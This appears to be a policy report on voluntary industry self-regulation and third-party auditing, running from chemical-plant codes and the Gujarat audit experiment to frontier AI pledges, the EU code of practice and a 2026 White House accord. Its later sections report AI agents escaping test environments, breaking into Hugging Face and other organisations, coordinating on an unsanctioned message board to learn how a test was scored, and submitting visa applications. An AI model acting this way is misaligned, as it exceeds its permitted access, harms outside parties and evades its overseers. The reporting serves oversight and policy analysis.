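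King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed "informed outsiders" who could investigate and penalise members. The industry was already moving towards outside checks. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that the industry had responded to their findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed an outside auditor to certify its management system.

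*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, so that an industry-wide improvement would not be credited to certification. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, it found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant change in how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Serious accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

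One likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, companies had to show they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard did not limit how much they could emit. A company with modest goals could therefore pass if its paperwork was excellent. The draft also cites Potoski and Prakash, who found lower emissions at plants certified to ISO 14001, the model for Responsible Care's certificate, so audits of management systems may work in some settings.

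### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, but many of their figures were false. A court had ordered the state's most polluting factories to hire private auditors starting in 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, took readings and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could close a factory that broke the limits or cut off its water and electricity. It could also disqualify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

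Although these safeguards were strong on paper, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely used them. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do properly. Auditors who took all the readings could hardly have stayed in business at that price.

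The regulator asked for help in reforming the system, and Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. Half kept the old arrangement. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost and leave a modest profit.
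- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also re-measured some of the factories under the old arrangement. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, they had reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%.

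Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false report of compliance. Some auditors inspected factories in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that were not paying them. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore does not fully explain the difference.

The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

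### Why the auditors changed

A simplified example shows how the parts of the reform worked together. It uses the real average fee and cost under the old system, but the new fee of 45,000 rupees and the 4,000-rupee cost of inventing a report are made up.

| Auditor's profit per factory, in rupees | Old fee of 24,000 | New fee of 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real audit, costing 40,000 | −16,000 | 5,000 |
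| Invented audit, costing 4,000 | 20,000 | 41,000 |

Under the old fee, an honest auditor loses money on every job. The new fee covers the cost of an honest audit, but an auditor still makes 36,000 rupees more by inventing the report, so re-checks have to make cheating unprofitable. If an auditor has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 180,000 rupees (36,000 ÷ 0.2). An honest team with 15 factories, the most the rules allowed, would make 75,000 rupees a year, so losing three years' work would be a large enough penalty.

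When auditors are assigned at random, they can no longer win future business by pleasing the factory. More honest reports can also give the factory a reason to cut pollution. Suppose a filter costs 300,000 rupees and an honest report of heavy pollution would lead to a closure costing 1 million rupees. If auditors report the truth one time in ten, the factory's expected loss is 100,000 rupees, so it doesn't buy the filter. If they report the truth eight times in ten, the expected loss rises to 800,000 rupees, and the factory buys it.

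The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy payments in the second year brought a further improvement. A scheme that copied only the central fund might achieve much less. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator often punished factories when it had evidence against them. In a purely voluntary scheme, a factory that disliked its new auditor could leave.

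### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how regulators affect whether industrial sites keep voluntary promises. They looked at American sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Sites that had made this commitment were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

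*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by Toffel and Short, found that sites which committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less. But the improvement appeared only at sites with clean records, so it would be a mistake for regulators to relax inspections of the volunteers with the worst records.

The finding about threats seems at odds with responsive regulation, which relies on the threat of severe penalties. The two are compatible if general scrutiny encourages companies to take their promises seriously, while companies that make a promise to escape a particular punishment mostly want to end the case. Companies that volunteer without a threat may also simply be better run. Boeing's 2015 pledge, made to settle a string of enforcement cases, had both warning signs.

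### The emergency-braking pledge

Carmakers kept a promise that was much easier to check. In March 2016, twenty companies that sold almost all new cars in the United States agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard by September 2022. The system brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. They made the agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund.

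The pledge set a test, a deadline and a target of fitting the system to at least 95% of each company's lighter vehicles. The regulator and the institute published each company's progress every year. In the first count, in 2017, only four of the 20 companies had fitted it to more than half of their new vehicles. By August 2023 all 20 had reached the target. The institute found that cars with emergency braking and a collision warning rear-ended the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them.

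This is a clear change in practice, although nobody knows how many cars would have had the system without the pledge. The system was already getting cheaper, and the institute already rewarded it in its safety ratings. In 2016, the regulator estimated that the pledge would make the system standard three years sooner than a formal rule could.

Safety campaigners had petitioned for a binding rule two months before the pledge and objected, with some justification, that the industry had set itself an easy test. A car approaching a stationary target at 25 miles an hour could pass if it slowed to 15 before hitting it. The pledge also did not require the system to detect pedestrians.

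The federal rule of 2024 is far stricter. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour, and must brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The regulator expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association sued to overturn it in January 2025, arguing that it demanded more than the technology could practicably do. The rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The pledge put a basic system in nearly every new car years before the law could have, but the industry resisted when the regulator required a much better one.

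### Rare disasters

Disasters on the scale of Bhopal are too rare to count in the way that studies count rear-end crashes or factory emissions. Suppose that a chemical plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster each year, and that joining a voluntary code halves it. The accident study of Responsible Care covered 7,929 plant-years (one plant operating for one year) among members. Over that time, the chance that no member plant had a disaster would be about 45% without the code and 67% with it. A clean record would be quite likely either way, so researchers could not use it to tell whether the code worked.

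Researchers can study smaller accidents instead, but these have to resemble the disaster in question. BP's injury rate, for example, was falling before the Texas City explosion. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a closer match, a separate count of chemical leaks, fires, explosions and accidents that involved breaches of the codes. They estimated an even larger reduction in these, of 86%, but the same doubts about the model apply. The Gujarat experiment shows how to get an auditor to report a known hazard truthfully. That would be useful in any industry, but an honest auditor can still miss a danger that the test does not measure.

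The 2004 voluntary scheme for American investment banks failed in this way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission let the banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, if they agreed to let it supervise the whole company. Five banks took part. When Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the bank had held more capital than the scheme required until its rescue. It had run out of cash because lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans, a risk the capital standard did not measure.

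Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Cox ended the scheme later that month and blamed banks' freedom to opt in or out of it. That was a serious flaw, but Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, failed the same week under compulsory supervision.

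## Frontier AI companies' pledges and the European code of practice

When AI companies made their first safety pledges to the US government in 2023, nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. The investment banks in the 2004 scheme at least had to let a regulator examine them.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had signed too.

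The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and governments. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. They would also help outsiders report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They promised to research risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

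The pledges' wording left room for interpretation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July text covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". A company whose models were less powerful than its rivals' could have argued that none of them counted. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Other phrases, such as "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams", were so vague that a company could hardly fail to meet them, as with Responsible Care's "ongoing reduction" of waste.

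In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already made the White House pledges. The other seven included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China and Elon Musk's xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will look for severe risks in its models and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks resemble the company-written rules in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but no agency has to approve them and breaking them is not an offence.

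### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They gave a point only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks and press reports. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on almost a quarter of yes-or-no questions is high, and the team attributes much of it to the commitments' vague wording.

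The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September group, by 69% to 45%, but the July group consisted of the forum's six members and Inflection, which scored 37%. Inflection's result suggests that signing early did not by itself lead to a high score, although one company is weak evidence. The commitments may have suited the forum's members best, since the July text named several of their models.

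Scores varied even more by promise.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report publicly on models and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models internally and externally | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Help outsiders report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

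The paper has two averages for model weights because it gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. The top figure is also inflated, because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got most of the points for marking content. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations. All 16 earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let it test their models.

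### What a score can show

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may not want to describe it. Some signatories had little to protect, because they mostly did not develop models. However, for each part of the promise on model weights, at least one company published evidence, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

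A high score does not prove good practice either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this and gave credit for any constructive step. Because they scored published documents, a company could write good policies, ignore them and still score well. They also could not tell what companies would have done without the pledges.

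In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on technical measures such as testing and watermarking, but less evidence that the companies were sharing information or helping outsiders report problems.

Some companies have claimed on doubtful grounds to have kept their promises. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publicly releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted this as public reporting but not as information sharing, which they took to mean passing on something that was not already public. Their reading is more convincing, because Meta's would make the two commitments largely duplicate each other.

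Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who find security flaws, as evidence that it had kept its promise on outside reporting. The researchers withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Salesforce could clarify this with one sentence on its website, but no testing body had the authority to ask it to do so, or to rule on Meta's interpretation.

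Anthropic has published a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, but note that it does not show whether Anthropic's actions are sufficient. They also recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge.

### A voluntary code attached to a law

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is also voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet duties under the AI Act that bind them whether or not they sign. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

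The duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the Commission's working definition of such a model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market got two more years to comply.

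Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the European code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, complaining that the rules would stifle innovation (Euronews, 2025). xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

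The Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and warned other companies to expect closer scrutiny. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. The code therefore works much like the consensus standards that the FDA recognises for medical devices. Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties to offer its models in Europe, even if it does not sign the code.

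### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees these providers. It can demand documents and information and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Lawfare reports that the office can also commission independent evaluations that include the source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

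Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though losing the European market might cost it more.

A regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026 sets out how the AI Office must use these powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

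The office is small for this work. It has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. INPO has roughly twice as many permanent staff to evaluate a few dozen power stations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on August 2, 2026. The next day, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a third for companies that build products on other firms' models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work.

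The European Commission intended to start by discussing compliance with providers, as it had already done for a year. In its guidance on the new powers, it calls these talks its "first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases that talks do not resolve, an approach close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 1 the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Most of those letters seem to have concerned copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a separate set of questions for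 selected developers of the most advanced models. The AI Office asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

The office then turned to two incidents from that summer. OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed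 since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of December 6, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January.

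### What the law adds to a promise

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores on the White House pledges, and both had signed the European code, but their models still broke into other organisations' systems. None of the eight White House commitments was specifically about confining a model during a test, so a company could have kept all of them and had the same accident. The pledges may have reduced other risks.

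The legal duties made more difference afterwards, because the AI Office could demand answers under the AI Act if it decided that the two companies had not disclosed enough. Under the White House pledges, outsiders would have had only what the companies chose to disclose.

Pledges can take effect faster than laws. The first seven companies agreed to act on the White House commitments immediately, three years before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for these models. Pledges can also include companies that a law does not reach, such as a Chinese developer that offers nothing in Europe. The White House presented its commitments as a temporary measure, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

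The European system still relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, object in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about evaluation results and the computing power a company has used. TÜV Rheinland similarly approved PIP's paperwork without testing the implants. The AI Office can examine the product itself, but its only known actions against AI companies so far have been to ask questions.

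It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents, because the Act exempts research and both incidents occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but legal experts have disputed this, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Stanciuc report. If the experts are right, a company might have to give the AI Office a full risk assessment for a model it sells, but not for an experiment in which an unreleased model attacks someone else's computers.

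## Government testing of frontier AI and the 2026 White House accord

The European AI Office can demand access to a model, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions. Two government bodies without that power, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, have been testing frontier models since 2024. Developers voluntarily give them access to unreleased models.

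### What the two institutes do

Both bodies began as "AI Safety Institutes", and their governments renamed them in 2025 to put more emphasis on security. Neither is a regulator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, and the British institute is part of the government's science and technology department.

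Their best-known work is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Testers measure abilities by setting the model tasks in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry. They test safeguards by trying to get the model to help with something it should refuse. The British institute also studies whether models could escape human control.

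In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Testers sometimes get more access than customers do, such as a version of the model without its usual safeguards. This helps because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

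The institutes are small for the work they have to do. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The British institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Even the British budget is smaller than INPO's, although reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models.

Test results go to the developer, and the public usually learns only what the developer chooses to include in its own safety documents. The two institutes did publish joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and warned that they had limited time for testing. CAISI is freest to criticise companies with which it has no agreement, because it does not need permission to test models that anyone can download. In 2025, for example, it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

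### Flaws that developers fixed

In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI's engineers initially thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but CAISI showed how to get past those protections. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

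Anthropic gave both institutes access to the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. The testers found a general way around them, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that method. Anthropic describes the work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The companies wrote both accounts, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. In each case, government testers found a serious problem that the developer had missed or underestimated, and the developer changed the product. Both repairs were fairly cheap, so neither case shows what a company would do if a test result meant giving up months of sales.

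### New agreements and a 30-day window

CAISI reached new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, the newsletter Superintelligence reported. Microsoft signed a broader agreement with the British institute on the same day. Neither the 2024 agreements nor the new ones included Meta or Nvidia.

In May, President Trump abandoned a draft executive order that would have set a 90-day window for government access to models before release. Under the order he signed on June 2, the government asks for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

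The order gave officials until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the order requires other officials only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, thus has a minor part in the government's main plan for testing models before release.

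Officials also had to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to a covered model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that selected "trusted partners" in the private sector would also get early access. The aim was presumably to let them repair their systems before attackers had the same model. Companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, but the NSA would need a developer's help to test a model before its release.

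The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but dangerously good at biology could fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements could still cover such a model, but only if its developer had signed one.

The administration kept the framework it produced in August confidential. In a September 9 letter, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, encourage regulatory capture and leave Congress to write laws without knowing what the government was already doing.

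Their request is reasonable. NASA keeps pilots' identities secret, but the rules of its reporting system are public, so anyone can judge whether the system is fair. INPO hides its grades but has publicly described how it sets them. The government may need to keep a benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on known questions. That does not explain why the government should hide who takes part, what they promise and what happens after a bad result.

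### Can anyone delay a release?

Neither the testing agreements nor the June order gave any American agency the power to delay a release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes the framework as expressly voluntary and not a system of compulsory licensing. The British institute has no veto either. If testers found a grave flaw on the last day of the 30-day window, the developer could legally release the model the next day. The European AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but only in the EU.

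In its letter, the coalition worries more about the opposite problem, that early access could let the government keep a model from the public. The order gives the government no legal power to do this. A company that wants government contracts might still hesitate to release a model against the NSA's advice, and outsiders cannot check whether the confidential framework includes an understanding about this.

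Developers can halt their own releases over safety concerns. OpenAI did so on September 28, when it stopped the rollout of a new model, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). OpenAI probably gave up revenue, which makes the halt better evidence of caution than a published policy. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and it alone would decide whether to resume the rollout.

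### The accord of September 29

The next day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 White House pledges, did not sign.

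The text is about a page long and bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
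- **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord's line about hacking fills a gap in the 2023 pledges. It followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The board committee is also a useful addition because it lets bad news reach people who can overrule the chief executive. Much of the rest was familiar, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps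 or had promised to.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The companies will therefore help write the code that their own auditors apply, much as oil companies did through the American Petroleum Institute.

### The December deadlines

The accord included no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump had announced in October. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

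| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

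The board review is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then.

These dates make it easy to check whether a company has met a deadline, which was rarely possible with the 2023 pledges. However, the auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Board committees could likewise hold their first meetings to review compliance in the same week that their companies adopt the standards, when they could do little more than approve a plan.

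### What the accord leaves open

Neither the accord nor the December dates set any qualifications for auditors. A company could choose a specialist in testing AI models or an accounting firm that has never tested one. Nothing specifies which models the auditor must examine, how much access it gets or whether it can run its own tests. Stan notes that there is also no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have not promised to publish the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

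Each company will presumably pick and pay its own auditor, since the accord doesn't provide for anyone else to do so. That auditor would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors that factories hired in Gujarat, and no engineers would recheck its findings.

The auditor's task under the accord is also narrower than the job the White House described in its December statement, which was to "monitor model safety". The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended. Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, one with modest controls could pass easily. Responsible Care's outside certification had the same weakness.

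CAISI, the one civilian agency with years of experience testing these companies' models, has no role in the accord and therefore no formal say in how they set up their audits. All four layers consist of the company's own staff, its board or an outsider that it engages. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" might leave room for a government tester, but no company has to use one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the task force's working group on the accord. CAISI could at least help define what a competent test looks like, which is the kind of work NIST exists to do.

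### For and against self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent suggests he was too pessimistic, because a small government team found flaws that OpenAI's own engineers had misjudged, though with OpenAI's help.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

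Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His criticism is strongest on the race, because an audit that delays a release gives an advantage to any rival with a more lenient auditor, and the accord does nothing to make the six audits equally strict.

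The people closest to the accord also disagree about what it achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it only "a start", with the White House adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done. The text leaves room for later laws. All the executives who praised the accord run companies that it might spare from regulation. Firms that sell AI audits have opposite interests on the details, but they also benefit from the accord because it brings them customers whether or not it makes models safer.

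### An order to report incidents

The Super Intelligence Force soon took a sterner tone than the accord. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) wrote in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately.

Its leaders added that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems.

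A shared reporting channel could be one of the year's most useful results, since a flaw in one company's test environment may well exist in another's. But the task force has threatened companies that report late with unspecified consequences. It has not offered companies that report promptly the leniency that American pilots can expect. An AI company that discovers an embarrassing incident nobody else has noticed may still keep quiet.

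### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in which they should have been isolated from one another. Much of what the public learned about the attack came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

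This outside scrutiny was useful because METR's account showed that hundreds of agents had cooperated, which calls for much better monitoring of what agents say to one another. A report that merely said a model had escaped from a test could describe one faulty barrier, which a company might repair in an afternoon. The finding about motive also suggests that developers should expect trouble from ordinary tests that agents are eager to do well in, and not only from models with hostile aims.

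But METR began investigating only after the damage was done. It also has no legal right to a company's records, so its investigation depends on the company's cooperation. The NTSB does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and it could publish 50 recommendations after the Potomac collision without risking that the FAA would block its next investigation.

According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the break-in, and executives had pressed for faster testing. If so, an internal team of the kind the accord requires would have helped only if it had the authority to slow that testing down.

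### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

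The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

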